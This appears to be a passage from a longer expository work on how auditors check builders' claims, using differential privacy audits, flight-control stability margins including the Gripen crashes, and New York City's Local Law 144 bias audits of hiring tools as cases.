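These rates are only estimates. If the auditor trained 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, standard confidence intervals put the true positive rate above 17.5% and the false positive rate below 1.9%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2, which still refutes the claim. With 100 models of each kind and the same estimated rates, the bound falls to about 0.8, which is too low to refute the claim.

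### The bug that made a model more accurate

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this method to refute a published guarantee. The paper audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose open-source code trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. Its designers claimed an ε of 0.21, with δ = 10^−5.

Tramèr and colleagues took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it stand out. They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 images, and another 100,000 on the same set plus the altered image. They guessed that a model had trained on the altered image if its error on that image was below a certain threshold. They guessed this for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of 28 to 1. The claimed ε of 0.21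 would allow a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. After a very strict correction for sampling error, the audit still showed that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The code mistakenly divided each image's maximum influence by the batch size of 4,096, although the clipping had already taken batch size into account. The program therefore added only 1/4,096 of the required noise.

A builder who judged the system by its results would have had trouble noticing this error, because less noise makes a model more accurate. Correcting it made the model significantly worse. The mistake is hard to blame on inexperience, since two of the system's six designers, Near and Darais, went on to write NIST's guidelines. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar bugs in other private training code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries,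 using a "grey-box" method that examines the software's internals as well as its outputs. The method is meant to serve as a "privacy debugger" during development, so builders would run the same test as auditors.

Without the definition, Backpropagation Clipping could not have offered a privacy guarantee for the auditors to test. But the auditors also needed to be able to train models themselves. They estimated that training 1,000 models, about eight hours of work on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim, but training a large language model that many times for an audit is impractical.

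### Auditing in a single training run

Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a model using only one training run. The auditor chooses a set of test records, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by how well the model fits it. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring were not, and can abstain on the rest.

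If the training is differentially private and δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98% for an ε of 4. An auditor who gets 900 out of 1,000 guesses right can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 2.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries in a dataset of 50,000 images. They assumed an auditor with very strong access, who could see the weights after every step and insert any gradient into the training. The audit's lower bounds were around half of what the proof allowed, or somewhat more:

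| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on ε from the proof | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Lower bound on ε from the audit | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With black-box access, adding ordinary training data made the bounds much looser. It's unclear whether this is because the attacks were weak or because the model leaks less to an outsider than the proof allows.

Part of the gap comes from the method itself. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes three programs with infinite ε that would look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit. One publishes a random record, which can show whether a single canary was in the dataset but leaves the auditor to guess blindly about the others. Another publishes the whole dataset with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, 99 out of 100 audits will find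 no leak.

In their last example, an algorithm takes a list of ones and zeros and reports only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knew every entry except yours could use the output to work yours out, and differential privacy is meant to protect you from that person. The auditor has chosen all the entries by coin flips and doesn't know any of them, so the output doesn't help. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference, and it also affects DP-SGD, which adds many gradients together. In their simulations with a true ε of 2, the usual arrangement of canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.49, and packing the canaries more densely raised it to 0.62. They also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, which makes the later canaries easier to identify.

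They hope that understanding these gaps will stop companies from using audits as a "fig leaf" for poor privacy. The danger is greatest when outsiders have little access. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run black-box audits can understate the real risk in the settings where people most need a reliable audit.

The choice of canaries matters too. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used an algorithm to design them and obtained lower bounds several times higher than earlier work, although the improvement was less consistent when ε was 1. With the older canaries, an auditor might have obtained a low bound because the test was weak and wrongly concluded that the model was private.

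### Canaries for language models

Researchers have started to adapt these audits to language models. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) fine-tunes models on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, with some emails replaced by canaries. Some canaries are generated passages that are moderately surprising to a language model. Others are pairs of words or word fragments that never appear together elsewhere in the data. The study trains models both with and without differential privacy, so it can test the canaries on unprotected models too.

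*SnapAudit* (2025) examines in-context learning, where private examples go into a model's prompt without changing its weights. Its tests include OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20b at a theoretical ε of 2. It also shows how an auditor can benefit from knowing the builder's design. If the system uses Gaussian noise, the auditor can calculate μ = Φ^−1(TPR) − Φ^−1(FPR), where Φ^−1 is the inverse normal distribution function, and convert the result to ε. For the attack with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, μ is about 1.48. If the auditor is right about the noise, this implies an ε of about 7 at δ = 10^−5, more than twice the 3.0 that the general formula gives, before any allowance for sampling error.

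### What a value of ε leaves open

Like any behavioural test, an audit of this kind cannot confirm a claim. If Tramèr and colleagues' altered image had failed to expose the bug, another image might still have done so. Assurance has to come from the builder's proof, along with evidence that the code matches it. A test result alone sets no upper limit on the true ε, but an auditor who also has a sound proof can place ε in a range, such as 1.8 to 4 in Steinke and colleagues' experiment.

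The mathematics doesn't determine what value of ε is acceptable, so someone also has to choose one. Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many deployments have used values up to 20. At 20, one person's record could make an outcome 485 million times more likely. They call the choice of ε an open question and say large values may still provide meaningful privacy in some situations.

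NIST (2025) published the final guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, to help organisations evaluate the promises "made (and not made)" when someone uses differential privacy. They don't resolve the question either, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, told NIST's news service that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". NIST called the draft a first step towards standards that would make certification possible. In the meantime, a public record of what others have chosen might help. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed one in 2019, and OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a version that began with 21 real deployments.

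Two systems with the same ε can offer very different protection, because the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. A coffee shop might protect each purchase with an ε of 0.1. For a customer who made 100 purchases, the guarantee for their whole history could be as weak as an ε of 10. An auditor therefore has to check what counts as one record, called the "unit of privacy", as well as ε.

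Even a small ε for each person limits only the harm that comes from including that person's data. Near and Darais give the example of a study finding that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess that a particular Joe likes them, even if he took no part in the study. The guarantee also doesn't help if hackers steal the original data. Because the noise is the same size for a count of 20 as for a count of 20 million, it distorts statistics about small groups the most.

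For language models, the hardest part may be choosing the unit of privacy. An email that one person writes about another could count as either person's data or as both people's. If a company protects each email separately and forty emails mention the same secret, the guarantee for that secret is up to forty times weaker than the company reports.

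## Flight control: safety margins that design methods did not guarantee

With differential privacy, builders and auditors shared a measure but had no agreed threshold. In military aviation, they have had both for decades. Under the usual rule, a flight control system must stay stable if its corrections become twice or half as strong as intended (the gain margin), or lag by an extra 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle (the phase margin).

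### What the margins measure

An automatic flight control system works by feedback. Many times a second, sensors measure how the aircraft is moving, a computer compares this with what the pilot asked for, and actuators move the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The system is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow.

Feedback can cause instability if the corrections are too strong or too late. Someone using a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded, then overcorrects towards cold. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the error, and if it is as large as the error, the oscillation never dies out.

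The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can rise before the system becomes unstable. Engineers usually give it in decibels, where 6 dB is about a factor of 2. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle. Unstable aircraft also need a minimum amount of correction, so they have a second gain margin for how far the amplification can fall.

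A standard textbook loop is *K*/(*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)), where the designer chooses *K*. Replacing *s* with *iω* shows what the loop does to an oscillation with a frequency of *ω* radians per second:

- It multiplies the size by *K*/(*ω*√(1 + *ω*²)√(4 + *ω*²)).
- It adds a lag of 90° + arctan *ω* + arctan(*ω*/2).

The lag reaches 180 degrees, or half a cycle, at *ω* = √2. The amplification there is *K*/6, so the loop becomes unstable when *K* reaches 6. With *K* = 3, the gain margin is 2, or 6 dB. The phase margin is measured where the amplification is 1, at *ω* ≈ 0.97. The lag there is about 160 degrees, so the phase margin is only about 20 degrees, and an added delay of about 0.36 seconds would use it up. The loop therefore meets a 6 dB gain-margin rule but not a 45-degree phase-margin rule. Lowering *K* to 1.34 would satisfy both, but the system would respond more slowly.

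Each margin measures how much one property of the loop can change while everything else stays fixed. With *K* = 3, the loop stays stable if amplification rises by 50% or if the delay grows by 0.2 seconds, but the two changes together make it unstable. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) calls this a major shortcoming of the margins. One remedy is to plot the loop's response at every frequency as a curve in the complex plane and measure how close it comes to −1, the point at which an oscillation sustains itself. Aerospace recommendations for this distance are typically between 0.5 and 0.75, while the example loop comes within 0.28.

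### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Optimal control seemed to offer builders a better method than adjusting *K* by hand. The designer writes down equations for the aircraft and a penalty for errors and control effort, then solves for the controller with the lowest expected penalty. If the controller can measure every relevant quantity exactly, it also has generous margins, tolerating any increase in amplification, a decrease of up to half, and 60 degrees of extra lag.

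Real sensors are noisy and leave some quantities unmeasured, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing information using a model of the aircraft. The combination, called LQG control, is also optimal under standard assumptions about the noise. In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's counterexample has two changing quantities, one control and one sensor:

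*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*,  *x*₂′ = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*,  *y* = *x*₁ + *v*.

Here *u* is the control signal, *y* is the measurement, and *w* and *v* are random noise. The designer sets *q*, the penalty on errors, and σ, the assumed intensity of the noise *w*. The optimal controller has strength *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and the optimal filter has strength *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the control signal has *m* times its expected effect while the filter still assumes that *m* is 1, the system can be stable only if every coefficient of a certain polynomial is positive. One of those coefficients is 1 + (1 − *m*)*df*, which turns negative when *m* exceeds 1 + 1/(*df*). If *q* and σ are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 10, and an effect just over 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Larger values of *q* and σ shrink this margin towards zero, and no choice of them raises it above 6.25%. Engineers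 had often raised the relative penalty on errors or the assumed noise as an informal way to make a design less sensitive, but in this example those changes made it more fragile.

The controller was optimal for the equations it was given, but its optimality did not show how it would behave if the equations were slightly wrong. Doyle concluded that LQG designers had to test the margins of each design. An auditor could ask for the same calculation, however sophisticated the design method. Doyle also showed builders where to look for a remedy by suggesting that they design the filter as if there were additional, fictitious noise.

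### When no controller could meet the rule

Theory could also show that some aircraft could not meet the 45-degree rule. Stein (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, describes how several teams designed controllers for the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. The aircraft was so unstable that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. None of the controllers met the rule, and the designers argued heatedly before they agreed that the limitation was real.

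They could have learned this from a much older result by Hendrik Bode. Feedback that suppresses errors at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and in an unstable aircraft the amplification has to outweigh the suppression. Stein's analysis implies that the peak amplification of errors is at least about

exp((π*p* + Ω₁)/Ωₐ),

where *p* is the rate at which the uncontrolled aircraft diverges, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which it must perform well, and Ωₐ is the frequency beyond which engineers can no longer rely on the loop to behave as designed. For the X-29 these were 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, which gives a peak of about 1.7. A peak that high guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees or so, and a realistic version of Stein's ideal loop achieved 35. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

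Grauer re-examined the calculation and found it useful for insight but too imprecise for setting requirements. Stein had treated Ωₐ as a property of the hardware, but Grauer found that the X-29's control law had raised it from about 25 to 40. NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft with a quieter sonic boom, also had trouble meeting the standard margins, and its engineers worked out lower requirements for its mission. An auditor can use Bode's result to recognize that a design has missed the target for a good reason, but still has to judge whether an aircraft with a 35-degree margin is safe enough.

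### Searching for the worst case

A margin calculation covers one aircraft at one speed, altitude and weight. Before a new aircraft can fly freely, its manufacturer has to show the authorities that the controller works throughout the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Engineers call this clearance. Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen, in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, describe how European manufacturers did it. The manufacturers laid a grid over the flight envelope and, at each point, tried every combination of the highest and lowest plausible values of uncertain quantities such as mass and centre of gravity. The standard required margins of 6 dB and 35 degrees for the nominal aircraft, and applied a smaller exclusion zone, reaching to 4.5 dB, once the uncertainties were included. If the aircraft failed to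 meet the standard in part of the envelope, the authorities could restrict how it flew there without rejecting the whole design.

The work doubles with each added uncertain quantity. Five of them give 32 combinations at each grid point, and twenty give more than a million. The true worst case may also lie between the extremes, which are the only values the grid search checks. Bates and colleagues checked a control law for a Harrier research aircraft using μ, a mathematical measure related to the smallest combination of errors that would make a system unstable. At three of the seven flight conditions, the worst case was not at the extremes. At 110 knots, on a scale from −1 to 1, the worst values for the aircraft's moment of inertia and centre of gravity were about 0.09 and 0.14. The grid search had given −1 and 1, which made the aircraft look safer than it was.

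Later work, such as *Worst-case parameter search based clearance using parallel nonlinear programming methods*, uses global optimisation to search for these cases. With a good model, all such methods let an auditor look for rare failures directly, which the 3/*n* rule for random tests does not. But the search covers only the uncertainties that someone put in the model.

### The Gripen crashes

Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter is unstable by design. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over central Stockholm in August 1993. The same pilot flew both aircraft and survived both crashes. About 15 people reported injuries from the second crash, including a woman who spent three weeks in hospital with burns. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official investigation of the second crash, attributes both accidents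 to flaws in the control system.

In Stockholm, the pilot moved the stick sharply to level the aircraft after a slow turn. The control surfaces could not move fast enough to keep up with the commands. The aircraft responded later and later, so the pilot's corrections made the swings larger. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the pilot is reacting by reflex and cannot simply choose to stop. Within about 2.5 seconds the aircraft was out of control. The software had a warning for this situation, but programmers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, and it appeared too late.

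Gain and phase margins assume a linear system, in which doubling a command doubles the response. This is no longer true once a control surface reaches its maximum speed, when larger commands mostly add delay. An aircraft can have a phase margin of 45 degrees for small movements and lose it during large ones.

Limits on the size of a correction cause a similar problem. Suppose a deviation *x* grows according to *x*′ = *x* + *u*, and the correction *u* can only be between −1 and 1. The rule *u* = −2*x* works well for small deviations. But if *x* is greater than 1, *x*′ is positive whatever the controller does, so the deviation keeps growing. Stein explained in the 1989 lecture that any unstable system with limited control can be stabilized only within some region, and used the first Gripen crash as an example. The second Gripen crash happened almost four years after the lecture.

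Saab, the manufacturer, had also seen a warning sign. While testing an earlier version of the software in a simulator, an engineer made the aircraft go out of control with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot repeated this with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient. Saab closed the report by ticking a box marked "No action". A review group also discussed the problem and called for further analysis, but nobody filed the problem report that would have started a formal change to the software.

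Statens haverikommission thought it reasonable to assume that pilots would not normally fly like that. But it thought Saab should have investigated further, because Saab's own simulations had shown that aircraft became much harder to control when their control surfaces were moving at maximum speed. Pilots also moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight. The aircraft that crashed was over 10% lighter than the test aircraft. Its stick was also easier to move and allowed larger roll commands than the one used to validate the software.

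The Gripen project had largely adopted the numerical requirements in US military specifications, which mostly described behaviour in which the pilot played no active part. Statens haverikommission noted that meeting them was neither necessary nor sufficient for an aircraft to fly well. The French authorities treated such numbers as recommendations and had test pilots carry out precisely defined tasks and rate the aircraft on a ten-point scale. For the Rafale fighter, engineers also recorded pilots' stick movements in a simulator, replayed them automatically throughout the flight envelope, and changed the software wherever the aircraft reached a physical limit.

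FlightGlobal reported that Saab's eventual fix used 11 software filters to limit stick commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. So the builder needed to understand the failure better as much as the auditor did.

### Collision avoidance by neural network

Neural network controllers are harder to check because their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes to recommend a turn for each situation. Researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network scored five options: no turn, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

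In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. Each network had 300 units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. If we know whether each unit's input is positive or negative, the network becomes a set of linear equations. But 300 units give up to 2^300 combinations, too many to check one at a time. Reluplex writes the network as a set of constraints, adds the claim that it breaks some rule, and looks for a solution. It splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. A solution is an input that breaks the rule. If there is none, the network obeys the rule for every input in the specified range.

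Reluplex proved several such rules, such as one requiring a strong turn in certain situations with an intruder nearby. It also found a violation. When another aircraft was at a very different altitude and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or indicate that no turn was necessary, but for some inputs it did neither. Some checks took hours, and others ran out of time.

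These rules concerned a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advice and aircraft movements. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed such sequences for the early networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Even so, they found situations that ended in collisions. An auditor could therefore have checked every proof about the individual networks and still approved an unsafe system.

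Stability proofs deal with the whole loop. A common method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along the system's path. In the earlier example with limited corrections, *x*² works for deviations between −1 and 1. If the controller applies *u* = −2*x* up to the limit, *x*² shrinks everywhere in that range except at zero. This proves that the controller can recover from any deviation in the range, and recovery is impossible outside it.

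In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang and colleagues trained neural networks to find controllers and Lyapunov functions together. One program proposes a pair, another searches for a state where the proof fails, and the first uses that state to improve its proposal. Once the search can rule out any further failures, the Lyapunov function is a certificate in the sense used earlier, because an auditor can check it without repeating the training. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues extended certified neural control to controllers that receive only sensor readings. The systems in this research are small, such as pendulums and simplified drones, and a certificate covers only the equations and region used in its proof. This limitation is a bigger problem for proofs about general-purpose AI.

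### Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators usually expect developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it. This is difficult when functions are "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements" (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, 2025). In 2021 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE issued a joint statement of concerns, which SAE published as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. According to Warwick (*Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*), it concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

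SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, had given a target of 31 December 2026. The European regulator, EASA, opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, after several years of publishing guidance. The US regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap in 2024 that favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems whose training has finished from those that keep learning in use. The roadmap does not give manufacturers a standard to meet.

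### Why margins helped both sides

Builders and auditors could both use stability margins because they had a physical model of the aircraft, with equations of motion that engineers can test in wind tunnels and correct after flights. The margins can also be measured in flight. NASA did this with the X-29, and the results closely matched the loop Stein had derived from Bode's theory. A designer and an inspector who disagreed about a margin would therefore know how to settle it.

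The authorities could also refuse approval. After the 1993 crash, Sweden grounded every Gripen until Saab and the defence procurement agency had reviewed the control system. That power had been less useful before the crash. The agency approved the final system report, but Saab ran the validation, and the same people could write, assess and close a report of unexpected behaviour. In France, nobody could close such a report without the authority's approval, and the authority's own specialists followed the design in detail.

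The margins worked least well for the pilot, the part of the system that engineers found hardest to describe with equations. When the Gripen's control surfaces reached their maximum speed, the linear margins no longer described the aircraft, and neither Saab nor the people approving its work could rely on them. If auditors had gained more from the theory than builders did, we might expect the margins to have stayed useful for inspection after they became inadequate for design.

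## Hiring software: competing definitions of fairness and New York's audit law

Two people can measure a hiring program correctly and still disagree about whether it is fair, because fairness has several precise definitions and a program can meet one while failing another. In 2021 New York City chose one simple measure. Since July 2023 the city has required employers who use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate that measure, and to publish the results.

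### Three definitions of group fairness

Suppose a program reads job applications and selects some of the applicants for interview. Call an applicant qualified if they would do the job well, and call the share of a group's applicants who are qualified its base rate, *p*. Definitions of group fairness compare the program's results across groups, such as men and women:

- Under equal selection rates, the program selects the same share of each group.
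- Under equal error rates, it makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. Its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants it rejects, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.
- Under predictive parity, selection means the same thing for every group, so a selected man and a selected woman are equally likely to be qualified. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV). For programs that give scores, researchers apply the same idea to each score and call it calibration.

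Suppose 50% of one group of applicants and 30% of another are qualified. A lottery would have equal selection rates and equal error rates, but 50% of the people it selected from the first group would be qualified, compared with 30% of those it selected from the second. A program that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have equal error rates and predictive parity, but it would select 50% of the first group and 30% of the second.

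### Why error rates and predictive parity conflict

Real programs are better than a lottery and worse than perfect, and for them equal error rates and predictive parity usually cannot both hold. The program correctly selects a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of a group. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which is three for every seven when the PPV is 0.7. Unqualified people make up 1 − *p* of the group, so the share of them it selects is

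FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the program selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the numbers come out like this:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
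| Qualified and selected | 350 | 210 |
| Unqualified and selected | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula in 2016. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated within each group, its average must differ between the groups for qualified people, unqualified people or both, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

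Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records in the two years after they were scored. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the ratings meant about the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

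The recorded base rates were 51% and 39%. If we apply roughly COMPAS's overall figures, a PPV of 0.62 and an FNR of 0.35, to both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 41% and 25%. So any program that was this accurate and met Northpointe's definition would have produced most of the gap ProPublica found. This doesn't settle which definition a court should use. The base rates are also open to doubt, because they come from arrest records, and police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct.

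The result means that builders cannot remove the conflict through better engineering unless they make prediction perfect. Someone therefore has to choose a definition of fairness before an audit. An auditor who insisted on both definitions would fail every imperfect program wherever base rates differed, including programs whose makers had done nothing wrong.

The conflict matters less in hiring, where a false positive gives an unqualified applicant an interview, than in criminal justice, where it can put a harmless defendant in jail. The applicant with the strongest complaint is the qualified one whom the program rejects, and a builder can equalise the FNR and the PPV together without contradicting the formula. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a definition that requires only that qualified people have the same chance in every group. They showed how to meet it by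 giving groups different cut-off scores. American employers cannot use that method, because since 1991 federal law has prohibited different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, so a builder has to change the model or its inputs instead.

Measuring the false negative rate at all is a harder problem. Employers learn how well people perform only after hiring them, so they rarely find out which rejected applicants were qualified. Performance ratings may also reflect the managers' prejudices.

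### The impact ratio

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* avoids this problem by using selection rates. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test a tool's disparate impact on the sex, race and ethnicity categories in a federal workforce report. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate.

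If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must also report ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A low ratio leads to an inquiry, which the employer can answer by showing that the procedure is relevant to the job.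 Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) puts the question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

Local Law 144 does not address that question, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Such a crude number is reasonably defensible because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was truly qualified or relying on managers' ratings. The auditor needs only black-box access, or even just a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes. The number also reveals a kind of unfairness that the other two definitions can miss. If an employer's past ratings undervalued women, a tool trained on those ratings could have equal error rates and predictive parity when measured against them, even while its selection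 rates showed that few women got through.

### What the definition misses

The impact ratio is a poor measure of a tool's quality. The imperfect tool in the table has a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and so does a perfect one, while a lottery has a ratio of 1. A low ratio may come from the tool, from who applied or from how the employer defines the job, and an auditor cannot tell which from the ratio alone.

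The ratio is also a poor target for a builder. The tool in the table selects 500 people from the first group and 300 from the second. If its builder made it reject 125 of those 500 at random, the ratio would rise to 300/375 = 0.8 without helping anyone in the second group.

For tools that give scores, a ratio based on the median can also hide disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 15 of the 20 highest scores belong to men. The published ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own, and they recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

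The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers who use the same tool. If one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, each has a ratio of 0.6. Together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1. Opposite disparities in different jobs at one company can cancel out in the same way. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

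A city could correct the cut-off and pooling problems without a new theory of fairness by requiring each employer to report on its own applicants at its own cut-offs, though the smaller samples would make the ratios noisier. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Its omission of characteristics such as age and disability is a choice about scope, not a defect in the ratio.

### The data behind 116 audits

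Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone.

This does not mean that half the tools discriminated, because small groups can fall below the 0.8 ratio by chance. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of selecting each applicant, whatever their group. It will select seven or fewer from a group of 20 about 13% of the time, which gives a ratio below 0.8 against a large group selected at 50%. With ten such groups, there is a 76% chance that at least one falls below 0.8. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which reduces this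 noise but leaves many audits without results for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander or American Indian applicants.

In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. The law's definition makes this impossible, because the auditor is supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these results to different readings of which groups belong in the comparison. Even a definition that consists of one division needs careful rules about which groups to include, because that choice can decide whether another group appears to have a problem. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and a third group 40%. If the auditor divides by 60%, the third group's ratio is 0.67. If the auditor sets the small group aside and divides by 50%, the third group's ratio is 0.8 and the small group's is 1.2.

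Missing data is a bigger problem, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people assessed, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate is between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose another 20 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anything from 40/120 to 60/120. The rate for men would still be 0.5, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

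Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. In 70% of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. A reader of a published ratio needs to know how much data was missing, and an auditor could report the range with almost no extra work.

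The rules allow auditors to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If every group's scores come from the same random source, the ratios will tend towards 1 however the real tool behaves.

One auditor nevertheless passed tools, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect.

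### Who has to publish

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies.

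*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined what job seekers could find under these rules. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information about 391 employers, mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the tool from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

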